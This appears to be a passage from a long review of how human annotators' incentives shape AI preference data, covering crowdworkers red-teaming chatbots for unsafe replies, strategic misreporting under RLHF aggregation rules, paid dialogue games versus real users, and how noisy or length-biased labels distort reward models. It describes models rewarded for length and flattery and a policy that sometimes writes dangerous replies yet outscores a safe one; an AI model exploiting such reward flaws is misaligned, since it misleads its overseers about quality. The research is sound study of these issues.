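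The real test might also be harder than the simulation. The buyer has to guess which model annotators use, and the models in the study are now several generations old. The method relies on people sharing judgements that an AI doesn't reproduce, and Zhang and colleagues expect the gap between people and language models to shrink. As it shrinks, the method will have less to measure, although copied labels will also do less harm to the data.

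### Learning how to hit the target

People who do what the buyer asks can also produce data that doesn't meet the buyer's needs. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) measured how crowdworkers' behaviour changed as they practised one such task, trying to draw unsafe replies out of chatbots. The workers chatted with one of ten chatbots and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people later checked the marks. The project collected 5,784 conversations, most 14 messages long.

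The workers got better at drawing out unsafe replies with practice. According to the people who checked the replies, each further task a worker completed raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 4 percent, and each further message in a conversation raised them by about 15 percent. The rise per message compounds, so the odds are more than five times as high at a chatbot's last reply as at its first.

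Xu and colleagues believe workers were finding the weak points of the chatbot they were given. This probably explains some of the rise in offensive replies within a conversation, but the workers' own messages also became more offensive as conversations went on. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 13 percent of inoffensive ones, so later replies could have been more offensive even if the workers had learned nothing. The improvement from one task to the next is better evidence of learning, because each task started a new conversation. The researchers also controlled for the fact that workers who succeeded early were more likely to come back.

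These workers weren't breaking any rules, and their data was useful. A safety classifier trained on it scored 80.8 out of 100 at spotting unsafe messages in similar conversations, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without it. The score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But the test conversations came from the same collection effort, so this result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle approaches these workers never tried.

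Working toward a target could easily make data less varied, although Xu and colleagues did not measure this. A worker might know one approach that succeeds four times in ten and expect a new one to succeed one time in ten. If the worker earns a bonus for every unsafe reply, repeating the old approach should pay four times as much as trying the new one. The buyer will then receive many examples of one weakness and few of any other. Workers who succeed also come back for more tasks, so a few people's favourite approaches could make up a large share of the data.

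Xu and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem. Many workers began with obvious profanity, which existing classifiers already caught, so the examples added little. The researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive topics instead. The odds that a worker's message was unsafe fell by about 30 percent, and the odds of an unsafe chatbot reply rose by about 21 percent.

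However, the odds of an unsafe reply doubled when judged by the workers' own labels. This may be because open questions on sensitive topics lead to replies that people disagree about. Or the workers may have become quicker to call a reply unsafe because they had been asked to find unsafe replies. A buyer who pays a bonus for unsafe replies should therefore have someone other than the workers decide which replies count as unsafe.

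Buyers could also encourage variety by moving workers between chatbots or paying less for each further success of the same type, though reducing the pay would require someone to judge which successes are of the same type. Limiting how many tasks each person can do would be simpler, but buyers would lose the workers who have become best at the job.

The study is good evidence that people get better at hitting a target with practice, but weaker evidence about pay, because the analysis didn't compare different rates or bonuses.

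### Exaggerating to move an average

Annotators who want to influence the finished model have a different reason to give false answers. Suppose five people rate how formal a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10. Four of them answer 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the fifth wants a 6. If the developer averages the answers, an honest 6 gives 4.6. By answering 10 instead, the fifth person can raise the average to 5.4, which is closer to what they want.

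If the developer uses the median, the result is 5 whether the fifth person answers honestly or says 10. They can move the median only by answering below 5, which makes the chatbot less formal. Answering honestly is therefore their best strategy, as long as they prefer results closer to their own ideal. A rule is called strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

Reward models are more like the average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews a proof that fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to people with different tastes amounts to holding a Borda count, a voting system in which each person ranks the options and each option earns points according to its place.

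Suppose five annotators rank four replies, with 3 points for first place, then 2, 1 and 0. Three annotators rank them B, A, C, D and two rank them A, B, C, D. Reply B wins by 13 points to 12. If one of A's two supporters dishonestly ranks B last, B drops to 11 points and A wins.

In a comparison task, this annotator would have to claim to prefer C and D to B. If C and D are plainly bad replies, golden questions might expose the lie, even though the annotator is trying to influence the model rather than save effort. If all four replies are good, nobody could tell the lie from an unusual preference.

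### The price of a strategyproof method

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care only about how the finished model behaves. The paper assumes that each reply has measurable features and that each annotator gives every feature a weight. An annotator can label honestly or as though their weights were different. The developer wants the model that satisfies annotators most on average.

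The researchers prove that annotators can manipulate two existing methods designed for groups with diverse preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare aims for the highest average satisfaction while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, and MaxMin-RLHF aims to do as well as possible for the least satisfied annotator.

Their example for the first method extends to three annotators. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, while reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Annotator 1 cares only about detail, annotator 2 cares only about warmth, and annotator 3 gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The developer has enough labels to estimate everyone's reported weights exactly, and combines these weights by taking either the average or the median for each feature.

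| Annotator 1's reported weights (detail, warmth) | Scores using average weights | Scores using median weights |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 1 and 0 | A 0.50, B 0.375 (A wins) | A 0.50, B 0.375 (A wins) |
| False: 1 and −1 | A 0.33, B 0.375 (B wins) | A 0.50, B 0.375 (A wins) |

When the developer uses averages, annotator 1 gets the more detailed reply by pretending to hate warmth. This raises annotator 1's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers annotator 2's from 0.5 to 0. The lie has no effect when the developer uses medians.

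In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make Pessimistic Social Welfare choose a model that is almost worthless to the group, even when a nearly ideal one is available. The proof uses an annotator who strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates their view of a feature that nobody, including them, cares about. The honest annotators don't offset the exaggeration because they have no reason to give that feature any weight. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how much damage a dishonest annotator would usually do.

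Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. With ten annotators, it may achieve only a tenth, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. It implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Everyone else may want the opposite of what that person wants, and the two fixed options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

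### A method based on medians

To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive for annotators to lie. They also assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model separately, so that adding detail, for example, never forces a change in warmth. Real features are often linked (a reply can't be both very detailed and very short), and the guarantees may not hold when they are.

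The researchers' method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is the set of weights that best fits a person's labels. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from their own labels.
2. Work out the range of weights that would also be consistent with those labels.
3. Take the median across annotators for each feature, allowing each person's weights to be anywhere in their range.
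4. Score every possible model by the lowest value that these medians allow, and choose the model with the highest score.

Lying can still help a little because the estimates contain errors. If each annotator labels n pairs and there are d features, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Quadrupling the labels per person therefore halves the possible gain. The limit also depends on how varied each annotator's comparisons are. They need to cover every kind of model that a lie might produce, not just the best one.

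Ignoring constants and minor terms, the model's shortfall from the best possible average is at most

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first part comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second part comes from estimating each person's weights and grows with the number of annotators. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second part, the developer would need four times as many labels from each person, or eight times as many in total. Many crowdworkers label only a few items, so this would be difficult outside a small, stable workforce. The paper proves these results mathematically and doesn't test the method on real annotators.

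### Giving accurate annotators more weight

If the right answer becomes known later, a developer can instead give more weight to annotators who turn out to be accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, propose a rule for doing this. Each worker states the probability that one of two answers is right, and everyone starts with a weight of 1. When the truth comes out, the rule updates each worker's weight:

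new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The number α controls how quickly inaccurate workers lose influence. Weights never rise, but what matters is a worker's weight compared with everyone else's.

Suppose a worker thinks the first answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. Their expected squared error is 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they exaggerate and report 1. With α = 0.1 and one such question per round, an honest worker's expected weight after 50 rounds is about 0.35, compared with 0.22 for one who exaggerates.

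Hao and Duan prove that honesty always maximises a worker's expected weight under this rule. They also show that a common method, which estimates the truth from the workers' own answers, encourages workers to side with the majority. Taking the median is strategyproof but doesn't identify the most accurate worker. Under Hao and Duan's rule, the group's average error per round gets steadily closer to the best worker's. With ten workers, the gap is provably no more than about 0.10 after 1,000 rounds.

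Few preference tasks have an answer that becomes known later. Hao and Duan's main examples of tasks that do are traffic reports, which road sensors can confirm, and reports of whether a radio channel is free. They note that ordinary tasks on Mechanical Turk can't be confirmed this way.

The theorem also assumes that workers want influence or pay for its own sake. Someone who wanted to steer the model could answer honestly for months to build up their weight, then lie about the one subject they cared about. The rule would gradually reduce their weight, but perhaps only after the lies had affected the model.

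### Would a paid annotator try to steer a model?

To steer a model deliberately, an annotator needs a reason to care about the result, some idea of how the developer combines the labels, and enough influence to make lying worthwhile. Most paid annotators probably lack at least one of these.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about the finished model, and the researchers' calculations don't include pay. But contractors may not know who the client is, as Katya's account of working for Mercor shows, and lying could cost them money if their labels fail a check. Some will still care about particular subjects. For example, a person with strong political views might choose the reply they want the public to see over the one they think is better written.

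An and Du point out that annotators can manipulate the result once they understand how the system combines their answers. Developers seldom publish those details, so annotators would usually have to guess. But annotators need little knowledge to lie crudely. For example, an annotator who wants a model to favour one side of a debate can choose that side every time.

This has less effect when more people label the same kind of question. Suppose 40 annotators, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, contribute equally to a set of comparisons, and each would honestly choose reply A 73 percent of the time. If one of them always chooses A, the overall share rises only to 73.7 percent, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies rises from 0.99 to 1.03. Because annotators can only pick one reply or the other, they can't exaggerate as freely as on a scale from 0 to 10.

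But if ten of the 40 do it together, the share rises to about 80 percent and the gap to 1.37. One person could also have a large effect on a subject or language that few other annotators cover.

None of these three papers documents a case of annotators lying about their preferences to change a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that people might misreport to promote views they favour. Hao and Duan cite real cases of misreporting. Weather forecasters have overstated the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence, and many workers on Mechanical Turk have lied about their background, experience or devices to get into better-paid tasks. These workers wanted more work, a much more common motive among paid annotators than wanting a different model.

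People with a stake in the result, such as voters who want a particular model to rank highly on Arena, are a more realistic concern, although the evidence about Arena voters also comes mostly from simulations. A company that hires contractors has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a strategyproof method, and would do better to spend the money on detecting careless or copied labels. A project that collects feedback from political campaigners, or from businesses that want a chatbot to recommend their products, has much more reason to consider a strategyproof method.

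## Do habits from paid games carry over to real users?

People who play the same game several times learn to say less, and a partner who remembers the earlier rounds can usually follow. But developers want an assistant trained on such games to understand customers who have never played them. The evidence suggests that this shorthand is a fairly small problem. A larger one is probably that recruits patiently work through someone else's task, while real users have their own goals and can give up.

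### How a pair develops a shorthand

*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* calls a pair's agreed way of describing something an ad hoc convention, or pact. Psychologists have studied these conventions since the 1960s by asking two people to describe the same pictures to each other repeatedly. In *The PhotoBook Dataset*, Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2019) turned this method into an online game, and 1,514 Mechanical Turk workers completed 2,506 games over two months.

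Each player saw six similar photographs, such as pictures of a person with a cat. Some appeared on both players' screens and some on only one. Three of each player's photographs had a yellow bar, and the player had to find out by chatting whether the partner could see them too. A feedback screen then showed which answers were right, and the next page mixed new photographs with old ones. Over five pages, a pair made 30 decisions and got 28.62 right on average.

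Players took almost three minutes on the first page and about half as long on the fifth. They sent fewer and shorter messages as the game went on but made more correct decisions, so they weren't just becoming careless.

The researchers compared the first and last descriptions of six photographs in each of ten games. The average length fell from about 10.0 words to 5.7, but the number of content words, such as nouns and adjectives, hardly changed (5.2 against 5.1). Players had mostly dropped small words such as "a" and "with", so a typical late description was shortened ordinary language rather than a private code.

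Some pairs shortened their descriptions even more. One player first described a photograph as "a strange bike with two visible wheels in the back". When it came up again, the partner called it "strange one", and the first player later confirmed it as "strange bike again yes". In the end, the partner just wrote "strange". That was enough for two people who remembered the first description, but someone who saw only the last message wouldn't know it was about a bike. Another pair ended up calling a woman holding a plastic carrot in front of a monitor "the carrot lady", which a stranger looking at the photographs could still understand.

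Haber and colleagues also trained a small program to identify which photograph a message was about. Its precision was close to 60 percent for first descriptions and about 20 points lower for last ones. The program recognised "strange" only when it had the pair's earlier descriptions. Across all messages, though, having these descriptions raised the share of correct photographs it found only from 75.9 to 77.4 percent.

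Newer models make better use of the conversation history. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested models that handle both pictures and text. Without the relevant earlier turns, the models beat chance but did much worse than people. They improved greatly when given those turns. A developer can therefore keep much of the meaning of shorthand by storing whole conversations instead of single messages.

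### How much of the shortening was due to the rules?

PhotoBook's rules also encouraged players to be brief. The instructions asked them to be as quick as possible and to describe only one photograph per message, and the chat box allowed only 100 characters. Workers earned $1.75 per game, plus 10 cents for each minute beyond ten, up to $1.50 more. Someone who finished in six minutes earned $17.50 an hour, while someone who took 25 minutes earned $7.80 an hour. The researchers mentioned the extra payment only at the end so that nobody would play slowly to get it, but anyone who came back for a second game would know about it.

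These rules can't fully explain the shortening, because psychologists had found it decades earlier in laboratory conversations, but the rules probably made it stronger. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) gives some support to this idea, using language models instead of paid players. It reports that models trained both to succeed and to keep messages short formed their own conventions, and that their messages to human partners became up to 41 percent shorter.

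Real users also have reasons to be brief, since typing takes effort. A customer who orders from the same assistant every week may well start asking for "the usual", so developers should not treat all shorthand as a product of the game. Shorthand works for a later user only if that user and the assistant share the history it depends on.

### What outsiders understand

Strangers can understand conventions more easily than the bike example suggests. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, gave people on Prolific transcripts from other people's games, in which the players had described abstract figures over six rounds. When asked to pick the described figure from 12 options, the newcomers were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing.

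Descriptions from the last round were only slightly harder to understand than those from the first. In one experiment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In another, the odds of a correct answer were about a third lower for last-round descriptions, although this drop disappeared in games where listeners could reply only with emoji. The figure being described mattered more than the round, because some figures were much easier to recognise.

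This is good evidence against the idea that players invent codes that nobody else can read. But the newcomers could see all 12 figures and earned 5 cents for each correct answer, so they had the means and a reason to try to work out an odd description. An assistant that receives a vague request often has no such list of possible meanings.

Speakers also adapt to their listeners. Boyce and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people went back to longer descriptions when they described the same figures to someone new. If annotators do the same, habits they form with one partner should mostly not carry over to other people.

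But some habits might spread more widely. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs formed conventions for one set of figures, and these carried over to figures they hadn't discussed. *From partners to populations* (2021) proposes that people hold beliefs about how a particular partner uses words and about how people in general use them, and that each conversation can change both. A worker who plays with several experienced partners who all understand the same clipped style therefore has good reason to expect that the next partner will understand it too.

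### Rules against private codes

PhotoBook let the same two people play together only once, so that it would record conventions formed within a game and not codes that players brought with them. A worker could play at most five games, and never the same game twice, although a returning worker could get the same set of photographs with a new partner. It also randomised the order of the pages so that players couldn't learn a pattern, and limited message length, partly to stop players from listing several photographs at once.

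These rules prevent a pair from developing a code over several games, but they do less to stop a style from spreading among regular players. The 594 workers who played the maximum of five games filled about 59 percent of the player slots. New pairs also needed an extra practice round because newcomers took much longer on their first page. A researcher studying how beginners speak could use only each worker's first game.

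In *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*, Udagawa and Aizawa (2021) relied more on removing bad games afterwards. In their game, two players each saw part of a field of moving grey dots and had to choose the same dot without seeing each other's screens. After each success their views shifted and they chose again, for up to five rounds. Players earned 25 cents for each success and up to another 25 cents for a long run, so a perfect game was worth $1.50.

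The researchers read every conversation and discarded those that clearly broke the instructions. In some, players had guessed before they had enough information. In others, they had relied only on a dot's colour, size and position on their own screen, although their partner's screen showed a different area. This removed about 3 percent of the conversations, leaving 5,617 of 5,804.

Udagawa and Aizawa kept failed games if the players had used a sensible strategy. This rule avoids the bias towards lucky pairs and easy problems in FLIGHTPREF's high-scoring test games.

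Reviewers who look for ineffective strategies won't catch shortcut communication, because it wins points efficiently. Messages such as "same again?", a suggestion to choose the same black dot again, therefore stayed in the data. Messages of fewer than five words made up 33.8 percent of the total, compared with 17.6 percent in an earlier version of the game where each pair chose only once. Most of these short messages were probably reasonable to send to a partner, and only a comparison with real users could identify any that weren't.

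### Recruited callers and real ones

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, compared the two groups on Let's Go, a telephone system that gave out bus times in Pittsburgh. The real users rang the transport authority's customer service line at night or at the weekend, when no staff were on duty. The 39 recruits came from the University of Pittsburgh and called the system from a laboratory.

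Each recruit had three assigned journeys to ask about and was paid for their time, with no bonus for success. This was typical of the field. In 15 earlier studies the researchers reviewed, nearly all participants had fixed tasks, and only two studies offered a bonus for completing them.

The comparison covered 102 calls by recruits and 200 by real users. Recruits used more words per turn, took more turns and spoke faster. Real users interrupted the system more, pressed more telephone keys and asked for help more often. The system collected enough information to look up a bus, and reported the result, in 80.7 percent of the recruits' calls and 67 percent of the real users' calls.

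The researchers suggest that recruits were more patient and tried harder. This seems likely, especially as one of the three assigned journeys required a change of bus, which the system wasn't designed to handle. But the gap in completion is less certain than it looks, because it was one of 20 measures and most recruits contributed several calls.

Real callers and recruits also began their calls differently. Most real callers asked about a bus route by number, because they already knew which bus they wanted. Recruits often began with a starting point or a destination, which their task had given them. A developer who had only the recruits' calls might have built a system for planning journeys, when many real callers just wanted to know when the next bus would come.

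Ai and colleagues say the two sets of conversations have a similar overall structure, and conclude that data from recruits may be good enough for some purposes. For example, it could help a developer model the order in which callers provide information. It would be less useful for teaching a system to cope with interruptions or background noise. The researchers transcribed only the opening turns of real callers, and 20 percent of those contained nothing but noise, compared with 2 percent for recruits.

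These differences can't be due to a bonus, since the recruits had none. But real callers differed from recruits in almost every other way. They had their own journeys to make and may have been calling from a noisy street. They had also rung a number that staff answered during the day, so some may not have wanted to talk to a machine.

### The case against artificial tasks

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, argue that much research on systems that people control by language lacks ecological validity, meaning that its findings may not hold where people would naturally use the system. They recommend starting with people who need help with a particular task, recording how they ask for it, and then testing the finished system with them.

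A clear example is VQA, a large dataset of questions about photographs. It was partly meant to lead to tools for blind people, but its questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to stump a "smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken themselves. These questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21 percent required the system to read text. Many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor. Models built for questions like VQA's struggled with the ones in VizWiz.

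The crowdworkers had done what the instructions asked, so better checks or a larger bonus would only have produced more questions designed to stump a robot. But VQA and VizWiz differ in the people, the photographs and the purpose of the questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

De Vries and colleagues also criticize games that don't correspond to anything people would do outside them. One of their examples is GuessWhat, which de Vries helped create, where a player asks yes-or-no questions to find a hidden object in a picture. They accept that such games are useful for trying out new ideas, but doubt that a small improvement on one of them will make any practical system better.

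Some games pass this test. They suggest that Minecraft would be a good place to develop a language assistant, because many people already play it and might want help. They object to tasks that nobody has a reason to do, which is why Shuster and colleagues cite them to support collecting conversations from people who chose to play LIGHT.

### Four ways in which paid games differ from real use

Assigned preferences change what people say. In MultiWOZ, a large collection of conversations about booking hotels and restaurants, each user had a script listing what to ask for. One user followed it closely and wrote, "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues think most people would just say "Chinese restaurant". The script also included a second choice in case the first was unavailable, so the search for a hotel or restaurant never took more than two attempts.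 Real customers often have to work out for themselves what else they would accept.

Copying of the task's wording is fairly easy to reduce. Ai and colleagues gave recruits maps and pictures of the required times, which left them little to copy. But the recruits still had no real need for the information, and they asked about destinations while real callers asked about bus numbers.

Players who are given a clear score know when they have succeeded. PhotoBook showed players their correct answers after every page, and FLIGHTPREF gave points for the right flight. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a difficult letter has to decide for themselves whether the reply is good enough, and may change their mind about what they want after reading it. Games with a clear score contain few examples of this kind of indecision.

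A partner who has read the same instructions already knows what the conversation is for. PhotoBook players could write "strange" because they knew the other person was looking for matching photographs too. A new customer may not know what an assistant can do or which details it needs. This could be one reason real bus callers asked for help more often than the recruits did, although the recruits had also had two minutes to practise.

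Paid conversations can be shorter or longer than real ones, depending on whether participants lose points, money or time by sending another message. FLIGHTPREF deducted points for each request for help, and PhotoBook's pay made slow games less profitable, so players had reasons to keep their conversations short. The laboratory recruits received a flat payment and had no reason to hurry, and they talked more than real callers, some of whom may have been waiting for a bus. A developer therefore can't correct paid data by assuming that the conversations are always too short or always too long.

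### Simulated users and real chatbot logs

Most recent comparisons with real chatbot use involve simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. These models aren't paid, but like many paid annotators, they are given a goal by someone else.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They summarised each person's goal, gave it to seven simulated users, and compared the resulting conversations with the originals. Six of the simulated users were general-purpose models instructed to act as a user, and the seventh, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages.

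| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per conversation | Turns per conversation | Difference from real users' feedback (0 = identical, 100 = no overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 7.0 | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Six general-purpose models | 309 to 2,102 | 4.3 to 7.0 | 25.4 to 45.4 |

The general-purpose models were wordier, gave more praise and revealed more about the people they were pretending to be. They also tended to ask for advice on how to do a task, while real users more often asked the chatbot to do it. A developer who tested an assistant only on these simulated users would probably get overly favourable results.

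UserLM was given the same goals as the other models but behaved much more like real users, so having an assigned goal can't fully explain why the others were so agreeable. Their training as helpful assistants is a more likely reason. However, UserLM had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, which supplied some of the test conversations.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 recruited participants with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, which made the tasks easier for the AI agents being tested. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found consistent differences between recruited people and simulations in nearly identical conditions.

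Recruited people therefore seem to be less cooperative than simulated users, and the Pittsburgh study suggests that they are more cooperative than real users. This ordering is plausible, but it combines results from a 2007 telephone system and 2026 AI agents, and nobody has confirmed it for all three groups on the same system.

Cooperative users can also get higher scores from an automated judge. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that such a judge gave simulated users' conversations an average of 0.851 out of 1, compared with 0.772 for reference conversations. Much of the gap came from length, because the scoring rewarded follow-up questions and the reference conversations were often short. A developer who used such scores to select paid annotators' conversations might favour people who are unusually talkative and helpful.

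The logs aren't a neutral standard either, because WildChat's users had their own incentive. They got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) warns that WildChat may over-represent technically skilled people and those who wanted to make forbidden requests anonymously. A few users were also extremely active. The study still found that people writing stories with a chatbot behaved very differently from what standard tests assume. For instance, they repeatedly returned to edit the same prompt.

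Liu, Yun and colleagues also kept only English conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task, so people who gave up after one poor answer aren't in the sample. Real users as a whole may therefore be even less patient than these figures suggest.

### When habits do carry over

Habits learned in a game can still work with new partners. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested this in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* using *Deal or No Deal*, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. They had copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play 500 games against each other, trained the model on the games with above-average scores, and repeated the process up to ten times.

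The researchers also varied how much the players' interests conflicted. If a player's items were worth X to them and the partner's items were worth Y to the partner, the player scored

X + λY

With λ = 0, players kept only their own points, as in the original game. With λ = 1, both received their combined total. With λ = −1, one player's gain was the other's loss.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then played 1,175 games against the models. They earned $1 for taking part and 10 cents per game, but most of their pay came from points, worth 20 cents each in the original game and 10 cents each in the shared-score version.

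| Version of the game | Model's average score with people, before training | Best average score after training | Games ending in agreement, before training | Games ending in agreement, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players keep their own points | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Players share the total | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

This is evidence that a model can learn from a narrow game without becoming unintelligible to people. But most of the gain came from completing more games, not from striking better deals. In the original version, each agreement was worth roughly 6 points both before and after training. The model had learned to follow the rules, stop inventing items and make proposals that matched the conversation.

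Some habits carried over badly. In the shared-score version, the models wrote longer and longer messages, often listing exactly what each item was worth to them. This worked well between copies of the same model, which read every word, but people sometimes didn't finish reading the messages and then submitted the wrong proposal.

In early trials with people, the version with λ = −1 failed to reach agreement in about 95 percent of games. The rules asked each player to submit the items they would keep, but the model had learned to submit the items its opponent should keep. Two copies of the model could still make deals, because both reversed their proposals and the proposals fit together. But if a person and the model agreed that the person would take three books and the model two hats, both would submit three books, and the proposals would clash and both players would score zero.

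The people in these tests were paid players rather than real users. They had read the same rules as the model, had assigned values, and earned money for every point. The researchers invited only about 15 percent of those who answered a screening survey and removed people who did poor work in the trials. The results therefore show that habits can carry over from copies of a model to carefully selected, well-motivated players, but they leave open whether the same habits would suit someone dividing up real possessions.

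*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara et al., 2025) suggests that the training method also matters. The researchers trained a small language model on seven dialogue games played between models, including versions of Taboo and Wordle. Imitating transcripts made the model better at new rounds of the same games but worse at other skills, while learning by playing and receiving feedback improved it without those losses. Imitation may teach a model habits specific to a game along with useful lessons, although the losses could also come from training a small model on a narrow set of examples.

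### How to isolate the effect of incentives

Researchers could separate the effect of the incentive from those of the task and the people by recruiting one group, giving everyone the same flights to book, and randomly assigning half to a flat fee and half to payment by points. This would be simple, but they would learn nothing from it about people who want to book a flight for themselves.

A more informative experiment would randomly vary pay among real users. For example, once callers had begun asking about their own journeys, the system could offer a random half of them a bonus for reaching an answer. Because the offer would come after the call had started, it wouldn't affect who called. The bonus couldn't depend on callers saying they were satisfied, since they could say so just to earn it.

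To separate all the causes, researchers could combine two kinds of people (recruits and real users), two kinds of task (assigned and their own) and two kinds of reward (flat pay and a bonus), making eight groups. By a standard calculation, about 160 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the gap in completed calls in Pittsburgh. Detecting subtler differences in wording would require more people.

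No published experiment seems to have randomised pay for conversations in which people express preferences. The proofreading experiments by Ho and colleagues randomised pay, but their workers weren't talking to anyone. Liao and colleagues changed their pay rules after early trials because a flat fee with a small bonus for a perfect score, as in the original *Deal or No Deal*, encouraged workers to finish as fast as possible. They don't report how much this changed the conversations. LIGHT's paid and unpaid contributors wrote for the same fantasy world, but people who click on an advertisement for a game may differ in many ways from people looking for paid work.

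Until someone runs such an experiment, developers can follow a cheaper suggestion from de Vries and colleagues, which is to keep training on data from games and recruits but test the assistant on a small set of conversations with its intended users. This test can reveal a problem before the assistant reaches the public, though not which incentive caused it.

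## What these behaviours do to a reward model

A reward model learns which reply an annotator chose, but not why. The harm from careless choices depends largely on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random carelessness

An annotator who judges a share η of items carefully and guesses on the rest chooses reply A with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2, where p is the share of careful people who would choose it. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.8, the probability of choosing A falls from 90 to 82 percent. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A over the other reply, so the gap falls from about 2.20 to 1.52.

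The better reply still gets the higher score, and a developer can make up for the guessing by buying more labels. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/η², so the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels at η = 0.8 as it would without guessing, and four times as many at η = 0.5.

However, guessing shrinks large gaps more than small ones. At η = 0.8, no reply can win more than 90 percent of its comparisons with another, no matter how bad the other is. This can change what a language model learns. Suppose a decent reply has a true score of 0, a slightly better one 0.4 and a dangerous one −4.6. A language model that always writes the decent reply averages 0. One that writes the slightly better reply 90 percent of the time and the dangerous one otherwise averages −0.10, so training should favour the safer model.

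If the developer fits scores to many comparisons of all three replies at η = 0.8, they come out at about 0, 0.27 and −2.0. The model that is sometimes dangerous now averages +0.04, so training favours it instead. (These figures, and those for length below, are illustrative calculations, not measurements.)

### Carelessness with a pattern

Now suppose annotators always pick the longer reply, instead of guessing, on the fifth of items they label carelessly. When careful people are evenly split, the longer reply wins 60 to 40, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher only because it is longer. Buying more labels doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of this false preference more precise.

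The habit can also reverse real preferences. If 60 percent of careful people prefer the shorter reply, the longer one still wins 52 to 48. The shorter reply wins only if more than 62.5 percent of careful people prefer it. A language model in training can then raise its score on almost any prompt by writing more. Deliberate misreporting has a similar effect if everyone doing it misreports in the same direction.

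Annotators seem to favour length. *PARIKSHA* (2024) reports that when two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, AI judges chose the longer one about 60 percent of the time, and people were slightly more likely to. This doesn't prove carelessness, since longer answers can be better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which also measured quality, is more worrying. It found that the clinical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer, and that higher preference scores went with worse results on safety-critical criteria.

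Reward models favour length too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length, bullet points, jargon, flattery and vagueness as features they overvalue, and suggests they may have learned this from their training data. *compar:IA* (2026), from the French arena of that name, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

Paying by the task encourages skimming, which could make this worse. It could also affect methods that treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests such a method and notes that it may treat careless labels from fast annotators as strong preferences. Annotators also took longer over longer texts, so the method may treat preferences between long replies as weak.

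Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing work could also gradually shift what raters prefer. They propose a way to audit data for such shifts, but it isn't yet known how large the shifts are.

### How much noise a model can tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of its labels, and used the resulting labels to train a small language model to summarise Reddit posts or give helpful replies.

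The researchers trained the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself and so needs no separate reward model. They counted how often the large reward model scored the language model's replies higher after DPO than before.

When less than 30 percent of labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise but did harm at 50 percent.

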